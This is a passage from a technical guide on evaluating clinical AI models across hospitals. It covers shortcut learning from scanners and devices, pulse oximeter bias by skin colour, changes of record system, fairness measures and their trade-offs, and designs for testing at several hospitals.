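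Suppose that 90 of 100 patients with pneumonia come from hospital A and 80 of 100 patients without it come from hospital B. Consider every pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without. A rule that ranks everyone at A above everyone at B puts 72 percent of these pairs in the right order (0.9 × 0.8) and 2 percent in the wrong order (0.1 × 0.2). The other 26 percent are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, even though the rule uses no information about the patients' lungs.

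The images contained enough information to identify the hospital they came from, even though the networks were not given it separately. A network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for 99.95 percent of NIH images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Hiding the marker would not have been enough, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each sufficient to identify the hospital.

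Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 percent of them had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

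The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise in the pooled test, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The hospitals also differed in more than their scanners. For example, the Mount Sinai labels included cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### Portable X-ray machines and severity

Staff usually X-ray patients in the radiology department if they can travel, and bring a portable machine to those who are too unstable, so the type of machine is a sign of how sick the patient is. About 80 percent of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded machine type came from portable machines, whereas all of the Indiana images came from outpatients.

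Machines can also differ within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards used portable machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used portable machines from Fujifilm. The hospital stored the Fujifilm images with light and dark reversed. A neural network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1 percent of the portable images from the wards and 32.8 percent of those from the emergency department, so the make of the machine could help predict pneumonia.

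A model that predicts death in the ICU could learn that patients X-rayed in the radiology department are well enough to travel. At a hospital that X-rays all of its ICU patients in bed, the model would then overestimate the risk of the most stable ones. Even where the shortcut still works, it may be of little use, because the doctor who ordered a portable X-ray already knows that the patient is very ill.

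### Whether a model depends on the equipment

A model may not use everything its inputs reveal. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tested whether predictions depended on such information, using 23,602 hip X-rays, of which 3 percent showed a fracture. Networks given only the image identified the scanner model perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and fractures moderately well (0.78). A model given no image, only process variables such as the scanner, department and order priority, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

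They then chose test patients without a fracture who increasingly resembled those with one:

| Variables matched between patients with and without a fracture | AUROC of the image network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than chance. The network had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital handles them, but little about what a broken bone looks like. The final step matched all the process variables together, so it does not show how much the scanner alone contributed.

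Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues, for which they had fewer variables to match. The network's AUROC was 0.99 with and without matching. A network can evidently detect fractures without relying on these shortcuts, so evaluators have to test each model for dependence on them.

The technology in both studies is now mainly of historical interest. Their networks were pretrained on everyday photographs and used images no larger than 299 by 299 pixels. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, instead pretrained a model on 1.55 million brain scans from a variety of devices. It outperformed earlier models in most comparisons across three health systems and 12 public datasets. But they fine-tuned it for each task and dataset, so the results show that it adapts well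 to new data, not that a finished version would work unchanged at another hospital. The health systems also differ in much besides their scanners.

*The Case for Local AI Development*, a 2026 article about detecting lung disease in former miners in southern Africa, still lists device markers among the irrelevant features that imaging models use. It bases this point on earlier research.

### Why a fairness correction may not carry over

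Networks can also infer race, sex and age from medical images and use them as shortcuts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. The networks were used to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality ("no finding"). For the three conditions, the fairness gap was the difference in false negative rates between groups. For "no finding", it was the difference in how often the networks classified ill patients as healthy.

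With standard training, the gaps between age groups in Boston reached 30 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then tried several corrections. One gave more weight during training to the groups with the worst results. Another, adversarial training, penalised a network if a second network could work out the patient's group from the first network's internal features. When detecting an enlarged heart, these methods could close a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults while keeping a similar AUROC. For "no finding", however, networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

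A network's AUROC in Boston was a good guide to its AUROC on the other collections, but its fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict its gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a finding and a demographic attribute. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three more.

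The reason is that moving to a new hospital can change the error rate of each group by a different amount:

gap at target = gap at source + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

One network classified ill women and ill men as healthy at rates only 0.1 points apart at Stanford, where it was trained. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. A correction at the source hospital reduces the first term in the formula, but it may leave the second unchanged or make it worse.

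Yang and colleagues also asked how to choose a network when only source data are available. On average, choosing the network whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps at the target than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the source. This is useful guidance for imaging models, but the evidence about race comes from a single pair of hospitals, because only the Boston and Stanford collections include race.

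Later work has found similar gaps in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) used five datasets to test a model trained on images and text. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reported that a simple change, training on altered copies of images, improved fairness and made race and other demographics harder to detect.

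### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, explain that it shines red light (660 nm) and infrared light (940 nm) through the skin and compares how much the tissue absorbs. Haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. The device separates the part of each signal that pulses with the heartbeat and calculates

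R = (pulsing part / steady part at 660 nm) / (pulsing part / steady part at 940 nm).

The pulse oximeter then converts R to a saturation using a table based on measurements from volunteers. Dividing by the steady part should cancel the effect of the skin, but does not do so completely. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the table can give readings that are too high for people with dark skin. Pigment may not explain the whole difference between groups. Advisers to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, pointed out that poor blood flow also contributes.

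Tobin and Jubran reported in 1990 that oximeters were almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients on ventilators. The subject received much more attention after Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. They looked for hidden hypoxaemia, a true saturation below 88 percent when the oximeter shows 92 to 96 percent. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* notes that it was almost three times as common in Black patients as in white patients. In ICUs at 178 US hospitals, hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 17.0 percent of readings in that range for Black patients and 6.2 percent for white patients.

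Estimates vary with the patients and the method of counting. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites an ICU study of 26,603 patients by Henry and colleagues, in which the rates were 6.2 percent for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. The comparisons include only patients who had an arterial blood test. In the hospital records described earlier, Black patients had this test less often, so those who did have it may have been sicker than the white patients they were compared with.

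Recorded race is also a rough substitute for skin colour. Newer research measures skin tone itself. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) examined devices that the English health service supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* provides skin tone data, which the large ICU databases lack, for acute care patients.

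#### From a wrong reading to a wrong risk

Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91 percent but the oximeter shows 94. The British early warning score NEWS2 gives 3 points for a saturation of 91 or less and 1 point for 94 or 95. If the patient's other signs add 3 points, the total is 4 instead of 6. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review, so the error could delay help. A diagram in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows how hidden hypoxaemia can lead to a missed ICU admission. A patient missed this way might never appear in an ICU database.

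The same happens in a logistic regression. If each extra percentage point of saturation lowers the log-odds of death by 0.08, a reading that is 4 points too high lowers them by 0.32. The model then predicts a 15 percent risk for a patient whose predicted risk should be 20 percent, and does not flag her if the threshold is 18 percent. If every patient's reading were 4 points too high, training would adjust the constant to compensate. An error that affects only one group is harder to correct, because the model may have no information about skin colour.

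Treatment can make the problem worse. Some scores divide the saturation by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a higher ratio suggests healthier lungs. A patient with a true saturation of 90 on 50 percent oxygen has a ratio of 180. If the oximeter shows 94, staff may reduce the oxygen to 40 percent. Even if the reading then falls to 92, the calculated ratio is 230.

Indirect evidence suggests that severity scores underestimate the risk to patients with hidden hypoxaemia. *Analysis of Discrepancies* found that these patients had similar organ failure scores to other patients at the time of the blood test, but later had more organ failure and were more likely to die. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence to say firmly whether hidden hypoxaemia harms some racial groups more than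 others.

#### What regulators ask of manufacturers

Regulators have mostly recommended better testing and have been slow to require it. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers include people with dark skin in their tests. Sleep Review reports that only 25 percent of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 percent before the recommendation.

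The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on pulse oximeters would raise the number of test participants from 10 to 150 and the share with dark skin from 15 to 25 percent, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA also wants manufacturers to assess skin tone by eye and with an instrument, and to label devices that perform comparably across skin tones. These remain recommendations, and Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing the document was only a second-tier priority for the following year.

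The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, asks applicants for clinical investigations to show how they will address bias, according to a government response published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The MHRA has also revised its guidance on oximeters and begun work on stricter rules.

Manufacturers usually report accuracy as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the oximeter and the blood test. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the company's figure of 1.6 percent for a new sensor tested across skin tones. An overall figure can hide larger errors in one group. If readings are off by 1 point for three quarters of the participants and 3 points too high for the rest, the overall error is √(0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9), or about 1.7. Evaluators should therefore ask for the error in each group.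 They also need to know when a hospital changes its sensors, because a model trained on readings from the old ones may need testing again.

### Changes of record system

In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision. MIMIC-III contains data from both systems, and the same measurement, such as heart rate, has a different item number in each. A program that looks only for the CareVue number finds no heart rates for MetaVision patients, although nurses recorded them.

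The effect on predictions depends on how the program handles missing values. If it fills in the average, the model treats a dangerously fast heart rate as normal. If the model includes a missingness indicator, the indicator becomes 1 for every patient. Suppose a missing heart rate lowered the log-odds of death by 0.5 in the training data, because staff recorded less about the healthiest patients. After the change, the model would predict a 13 percent risk for a patient whose risk should be 20 percent, even if all other inputs were correct.

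Researchers can avoid much of this by translating the item numbers into common clinical concepts before training. They still need to check units and definitions, and translation cannot recover a value that the new system no longer collects. It also does not remove differences in timing, such as when one system stores a drug infusion as a series of hourly rates and another stores it as a start time, an end time and a single rate.

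A change of record system also coincides with other changes, such as new treatments. If a model performs worse on MIMIC-IV than on the CareVue part of MIMIC-III, the cause may be the new software, the later treatments, or both.

### Equipment checks for an ICU model

Very little of this evidence concerns ICU models built from tables of measurements. Zech, Badgeley, Yang and their colleagues studied medical images, and none of them predicted death or organ failure in intensive care. The oximeter studies included many ICU patients but tested sensors, not prediction models. Equipment may affect table-based models less, because a device can leave traces in far fewer places in a table than in an image. The evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for each model.

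**Testing whether the inputs identify the hospital or device.** The evaluator trains a second model to predict the hospital or device from the clinical model's inputs, then tests it on patients not used in training. Tables can contain very specific clues. For example, a hospital that measures temperature in whole degrees Fahrenheit and converts the results will have many readings of 36.67 and 37.22 °C and none of 36.9. A high AUROC may also reflect differences between the patients, so the evaluator should repeat the test on patients matched by age, diagnosis and severity. If the second model still succeeds, the clinical model could use the clues but does not necessarily do so. To check whether it does, the evaluator can compare the clinical model's AUROC within each hospital with its AUROC on pooled patients, or build matched test sets as Badgeley and colleagues did.

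**Paired measurements.** For each arterial blood test, the evaluator finds the closest oximeter reading within ten minutes and calculates the difference. The evaluator should report the average difference, the root mean square error and the rate of hidden hypoxaemia separately for each patient group and, if possible, each device. Evaluators can similarly compare a blood pressure cuff with an arterial pressure line, or a bedside glucose meter with the laboratory. They can then replace the less accurate values with the more accurate ones, run the model again and count how many patients in each group cross the threshold. This directly measures how measurement errors affect predictions, but only for patients who had both measurements.

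**Testing performance by device within one hospital** holds many local policies constant. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues, 2023) took this approach to an X-ray model, comparing its performance across ways of acquiring the image and across patient groups. However, different wards often use different devices, so the patients may differ too. It is more informative to compare performance before and after a ward replaces its monitors, if the ward continues to treat the same kinds of patients. When a hospital adopts a new record system, the evaluator can compare the loss of performance across the change with the loss between other pairs of consecutive years.

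Sample size limits all of these comparisons. If a ward treats 500 patients after a change of monitor and 9 percent die, there are 45 deaths. A group that accounts for 15 percent of those deaths has about seven, too few to estimate a useful false negative rate. Paired readings are much more plentiful, so a faulty sensor will usually be easier to detect than its effect on missed deaths.

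## Choosing the patient groups, threshold and fairness measures

Before running the model on any hospital's data, the evaluator should write down which patient groups to compare, which outcome and threshold to use, and which error matters most for the intended use. Comparing four pairs of groups at three thresholds on five measures gives 60 results. Even if no real gap exists, about three of them will look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. An evaluator who chooses among the results afterwards could therefore justify either rejecting or approving the model.

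### Patient groups

Race is hard to use because hospitals record it inconsistently. An administrator usually asks the patient or family, or copies an earlier record. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) cites a study in which 56 US health care institutions used ten different schemes for recording race and ethnicity.

*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the records of three Michigan health systems with what 4,333 parents reported about their children's race. The systems offered 6, 17 and 49 racial categories. After the researchers merged these into five or six broad ones, the records matched the parents' answers for 79 to 88 percent of children. At least 97 percent of the children recorded as Black were Black according to their parents, but the records identified only 71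 percent of Black children at one system and 91 percent at another. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a similar figure, 70.9 percent, from another comparison with self-reported race. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that errors varied widely between Florida hospitals.

Such errors can make a fairness gap appear to differ between hospitals. Suppose that at two hospitals a model misses 40 percent of deaths among Black patients and 25 percent among white patients, and that each hospital has 100 deaths in each group. The first hospital records everyone's race correctly, so its measured gap is 15 percentage points. The second records 30 of the Black patients who died as white. The model misses 37 of the 130 deaths in its recorded white group, or 28.5 percent, so its measured gap is only 11.5 points.

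The link between missing ethnicity and death that Shi and colleagues found in MIMIC-III also appears in newer data. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) reports that race was unknown for 22.7 percent of the patients who died in a Boston hospital's ICUs and 11.5 percent of the survivors. Some patients whose race was unknown may have been too ill to go through normal registration. The researchers searched 258 charts for the missing information and found it in only 14 percent.

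*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested an updated version of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores the condition of six organ systems. In MIMIC-IV, the score performed similarly across the recorded racial groups. But it underestimated deaths among patients of unknown race, 14.1 percent of whom died in the ICU, compared with 7.2 percent of all patients. The evaluator should therefore count these patients and also test the model on them separately.

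Broad categories can also hide gaps in performance. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided 418,000 emergency department visits in Boston into 26 finer groups within the White, Black, Asian and Hispanic categories. They tested models for three outcomes using four measures. In 9 of the 12 combinations, performance varied more within the broad categories than between them. For example, the White category in the database includes Brazilian patients. Doctors admitted them to hospital less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of those who were admitted. The differences were less consistent for the outcome closest to intensive care (death in hospital, or a transfer to the ICU within 12 hours).

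Checking race and age separately can miss a gap in a combination of the two. Suppose 200 women die, 50 in each of four groups. The model misses 20 older Black women, 10 younger Black women, 10 older white women and 20 younger white women. The false negative rate is 30 percent for each race and each age group, but 40 percent for older Black women.

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts death using MIMIC-III. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged patients who die over a range of thresholds, was 0.61 for all patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Death rates probably explain part of the difference, because random guessing gives a value equal to the death rate, which was 9 percent for Black patients and 13 percent overall.

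Small numbers of deaths make such combinations even harder to evaluate than single groups. The severity score study described below includes about six deaths among Black patients per eICU hospital, roughly three of them among women. The evaluator should choose a few combinations in advance and set a minimum number of deaths for each.

### Outcome and threshold

The outcome should be an event that staff can act on and that all the hospitals define the same way. When discharge policies differ, for example, deaths within 30 days are easier to compare than deaths in hospital.

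The threshold depends on how many false alarms staff would accept to catch one more death. If they would accept nine, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. In general, for a threshold t,

t / (1 − t) = harm of a false alarm / benefit of a correct flag.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, derive this rule from the value of each possible result of a decision.

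Singh and colleagues set the threshold at the target hospital's death rate. This implies that correctly flagging one patient who will die is worth 11.5 false alarms where 8 percent of patients die, but only about six where 14 percent do. An evaluator comparing hospitals should normally use the same threshold at each, unless a false alarm has worse consequences at one of them.

### Measuring the gaps

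Suppose group A has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die, and group B has 200 patients, of whom 20 die. The model flags 75 of the patients who die in A and 12 of those who die in B, so it misses 25 deaths in A (25 percent) and 8 in B (40 percent). Overall, it misses 33 of 120 deaths, or 27.5 percent. This is close to the rate in A because most of the deaths are there, so the gap of 15 percentage points between the groups can't be seen from the overall rate.

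The model also flags 180 of the 900 survivors in A and 27 of the 180 survivors in B at a threshold of 10 percent. In the table, TP is the number of flagged patients who die, FN the number of unflagged patients who die, FP the number of flagged survivors, TN the number of unflagged survivors, and N the group size. The AUROCs and predicted deaths are also invented.

| Measure | Formula for each group | A | B | Gap (B − A) |
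|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 25% | 40% | +15 points |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| AUROC | Probability that a patient who dies has a higher predicted risk than a survivor | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Calibration: observed-to-expected ratio | Deaths / sum of predicted risks | 100/100 = 1.00 | 20/16 = 1.25 | +0.25 |
| Net benefit | TP/N − (t / (1 − t)) × FP/N | 0.055 | 0.045 | −0.010 |

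An observed-to-expected ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk in that group. Like a hospital's total, the ratio can hide errors that cancel out. If half of a group has a predicted risk of 10 percent and dies at a rate of 5 percent, and the other half has a predicted risk of 20 percent and dies at a rate of 25 percent, the ratio is still 1. The expected calibration error avoids this problem. The evaluator sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and calculates

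expected calibration error = Σ (share of the group in the bin) × |death rate in the bin − average predicted risk in the bin|.

Here it is 5 percentage points. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for checking clinical models by patient group, recommends reporting the largest error in any bin as well as the average error. In its tests, the largest error was about five times the average, and the group the model served worst could differ depending on which measure was used.

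At a threshold of 10 percent, net benefit counts each correct flag as 1 and subtracts 1/9 for each false alarm. Group A's value of 0.055 is equivalent to 55 correct flags per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. As *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains, net benefit depends on the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. It is positive only when that share exceeds the threshold.

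Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that ordinary net benefit is misleading when death rates differ between groups. If staff flag nobody, it is zero in every group, although the group with more deaths loses more. They propose

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit,

where π is the outcome rate and λ is the share of outcomes that treatment would prevent among correctly flagged patients. With nobody flagged, a group with a 5 percent death rate has a value of 0.95 and one with a 20 percent death rate has 0.80. In intensive care, λ may be hard to estimate, because few hospitals know how many deaths an alert prevents.

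Their work also shows that narrowing a gap between groups can make things worse. In a British example about diabetes prevention, selecting a random 5 percent of people for the programme narrowed the gap between white and Asian people but left both groups worse off than selecting nobody.

### Which measure suits which use

The main danger with a warning system is a missed case. For sepsis alerts, *KAISEN* prioritizes equal false negative rates, provided alarms don't become so frequent that staff stop responding. The evaluator should therefore report the false positive rate too. False alarms matter less for readmission predictions, where staff have days to respond.

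A triage aid may require the opposite emphasis. If a hospital short of ventilators gives lower priority to patients who are likely to die, the most harmful error is overestimating the risk of someone who would have survived. The evaluator should first compare calibration between groups, especially near the cutoff, and then compare false positive rates. If a high predicted risk instead gets a patient a bed sooner, underestimating risk is more harmful.

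*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* gives an example of unequal calibration in scores for rationing life support. In its validation data, SOFA predicted that 13.2 percent of Hispanic patients would die, but 8.9 percent did. It predicted that 13.7 percent of white patients would die, and 14.5 percent did. Adding age to the score lowered the prediction for Hispanic patients to 11.9 percent, which was still too high.

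A comparison of hospitals doesn't need a threshold, because it uses the sum of predicted risks. The appropriate measure is the observed-to-expected ratio for each group at each hospital. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024), which examines a model for such comparisons, warns that systematic differences in documentation can make a hospital look better or worse than others.

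### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When death rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot be well calibrated in every group and also have the same error rates in each. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 40 or 10 percent, both figures are exactly right in both groups, and the threshold is 20 percent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 40% risk (flagged) | 500, of whom 200 die | 200, of whom 80 die |
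| Patients with a 10% risk (not flagged) | 500, of whom 50 die | 800, of whom 80 die |
| Death rate | 25% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 50/250 = 20% | 80/160 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 300/750 = 40% | 120/840 = 14% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses half of the deaths in group 2 and only a fifth of those in group 1. A larger share of the deaths in group 2 occur among low-risk patients because the group has more low-risk patients.

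*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a general version of this result. It considered three conditions: the risks are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average risk in both groups, and people who don't have it also receive the same average risk in both groups. All three can hold exactly only if prediction is perfect or the outcome rates are equal, and approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The example violates the second condition, because patients who die have an average predicted risk of 34 percent in group 1 and 25 percent in group 2.

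Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a related result while studying a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If p is the outcome rate and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

In the example, PPV is 40 percent in both groups, but p / (1 − p) is 0.33 in group 1 and 0.19 in group 2, so the groups must differ in false positive rate, false negative rate or both. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that groups can have the same PPV and false negative rate if their false positive rates differ.

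As *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues, staff can keep the calibrated risks and equalise the errors in the decisions based on them. But to reduce group 2's false negative rate to 20 percent, they would have to flag 480 of its 800 low-risk patients at random, while flagging none of the equally low-risk patients in group 1. This would raise group 2's false positive rate from 14 to 66 percent.

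#### How a hospital's death rates affect the gap

The same model can therefore show a gap in false negative rates at one hospital and none at another. If both groups at a hospital had group 1's mix of risks, both would have a false negative rate of 20 percent. If one had group 2's mix instead, their rates would differ by 30 percentage points, although patients with the same predicted risk would still die at the same rate. Movva and colleagues found that false negative and false positive rates were correlated with outcome rates across their 26 groups, while the AUROC was not.

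Death rates vary more by race in some databases than in others. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) reports ICU death rates in MIMIC of 14.6 percent for Asian, 12.1 percent for white, 9.7 percent for Black and 8.4 percent for Hispanic patients. In the eICU data used in the severity score study, hospital death rates for the same groups ranged only from 8.0 to 9.0 percent. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates may therefore be sharper at MIMIC's Boston hospital than in eICU as a whole, though individual eICU hospitals could differ.

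Admission policy can also change the error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that adding low-risk people to a group lowers its false positive rate. Suppose the hospital admits another 160 patients from group 2 for observation, the model flags none of them, and all survive. The group's false positive rate falls from 14 percent (120/840) to 12 percent (120/1,000), although nothing has changed for the other patients.

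Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness, because even the best possible model generally performs differently on groups that differ. A gap in error rates is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

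### Severity scores in eICU and MIMIC-III

*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It tested how well two scores predicted death in hospital: APACHE IVa on 122,919 eICU admissions, and OASIS, a simpler score with ten variables, on 43,823 MIMIC-III admissions.

| | Hispanic | Black | White | Asian |
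|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa in eICU: AUROC | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| APACHE IVa in eICU: observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| OASIS in MIMIC-III: AUROC | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| OASIS in MIMIC-III: observed-to-expected ratio | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Neither score had a clearly lower AUROC for Black or Hispanic patients. However, both scores overestimated deaths in every group, and most for Black and Hispanic patients. For every 100 deaths OASIS predicted within a group, 95 occurred for Asian patients and 64 for Hispanic patients.

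Overestimating risk in a warning system would tend to produce more false alarms and fewer missed deaths, but in ventilator rationing it could lead to patients losing treatment. Guidelines in New York and Michigan proposed reviewing whether to continue treatment for some patients with SOFA scores of 8 to 11. In MIMIC-III, from Boston, 18.2 percent of Hispanic patients with such scores on admission died, compared with 28.5 percent of white patients. In eICU, the figures were 28.6 percent for Hispanic patients and 27.8 percent for white patients. The MIMIC-III difference is based on only 30 deaths of Hispanic patients.

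Unequal calibration also distorts comparisons between hospitals. Suppose Black patients account for 80 percent of expected deaths at one hospital and 20 percent at another, and white patients account for the rest. With the APACHE IVa ratios in the table, the hospitals' overall ratios would be 0.69 and 0.74. The first hospital would appear to have 7 percent fewer deaths relative to expectation, even if both provided identical care.

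The study could not establish why the ratios differ. One reason may be that long-term conditions, such as kidney disease, raise some patients' scores without making them more acutely ill. The Black and Hispanic patients were also younger, although both scores take age into account.

### Several measures and finer groups in MIMIC-IV

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested whether conclusions about a fairness correction depend on the choice of measure and patient groups. They trained a neural network to predict death on 17,883 MIMIC-IV stays and tested it on 4,400 others, of which 494 ended in death. They compared the original model with several modified versions.

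One version, which gave patients different weights during training, had high accuracy, a high AUROC and a false positive rate close to zero. But its median false negative rates were roughly 55 to 85 percent across ethnic groups, compared with about 4 to 30 percent for the other versions. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that flagged nobody would be right for 89 percent of the patients.

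Another version retrained the final part of the network on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. This reduced the false positive rate from about 31 to 23 percent for patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. The false negative rate for each insurance group stayed at around 20 percent or lower.

Al Noman and colleagues then examined the results of this version of the model for all 30 combinations. The model missed 19.5 percent of deaths among Black patients overall. Among Black women with Medicare, most of them presumably older, it missed 1 of 18 deaths (6 percent). Among Black women in the "other" insurance category, it missed 3 of 5 (60 percent), but with so few deaths, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 88 percent.

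Larger groups give more reliable estimates. The false negative rate was 22 percent for white men with Medicare, based on 101 deaths, and 32 percent for white women with other insurance, based on 41 deaths. Among patients of "other" ethnicity, the false positive rate was 28 percent overall but ranged from 21 to 37 percent across four large subgroups.

These error rates all depend on a threshold of 0.5, which would imply that a false alarm is as harmful as a missed death. The results for white patients also suggest poor calibration. The model flagged about 227 of the 304 who died and 555 of the 2,693 who survived. Only 29 percent of the flagged patients died, although the model had given each of them a risk of at least 50 percent. Staff who took those predicted risks literally when rationing treatment would be far too pessimistic about the flagged patients.

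## Setting up a test across several hospitals

After choosing the patient groups, threshold and measures, the evaluator decides which patients to train on and which to test on. Only some ways of dividing the patients measure how a model will do at a new hospital, though others appear to.

### Six test designs

| Design | How it works | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of patients | Every hospital supplies both training and test patients | How well will the model do on further patients at the same hospitals? |
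| Split by hospital | Some hospitals supply only training patients, the others only test patients | How well does one model do at hospitals it was not trained on? |
| Leave-one-hospital-out testing | Each hospital in turn is the test hospital, with all the others used for training | How much does performance vary from one new hospital to another? |
| Train-on-one, test-on-another matrix | A separate model for each hospital, tested at every other hospital | Between which hospitals can a model move safely? |
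| Split by region | Training in one part of the country, testing in another | Does the model still work where patients and care differ more widely? |
| Later period at the same hospital | Training on earlier years, testing on later ones | How well does the model cope with change over time? |

The matrix gives the most detail. Singh and colleagues had data on 70,126 hospitalisations at 179 US hospitals. They used a matrix for ten hospitals, giving 90 pairs of source and target hospitals, and also compared regions. Each model in a matrix learns from a single hospital, so it may perform poorly only because that hospital was small. Training every model on the same number of patients avoids this problem.

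Leave-one-hospital-out testing makes fuller use of the data, but with 20 hospitals it produces 20 slightly different models, none of which a hospital would actually use. It therefore tests the method of building models rather than the finished model. Testing the finished model requires external validation at hospitals that played no part in building it.

Testing a model on patients from a later period is the easiest option to arrange because it needs only one hospital. HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* describes how researchers in Leiden retrained a model of readmission and death on data from 2011 to 2015, then on data from 2011 to 2017, and tested it on patients from 2018–19. Testing on later patients can't replace testing at another hospital. Pike's observation patterns, for example, improved predictions for later patients in Boston but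 gave no clear benefit in eICU.

### Why a random split overstates performance

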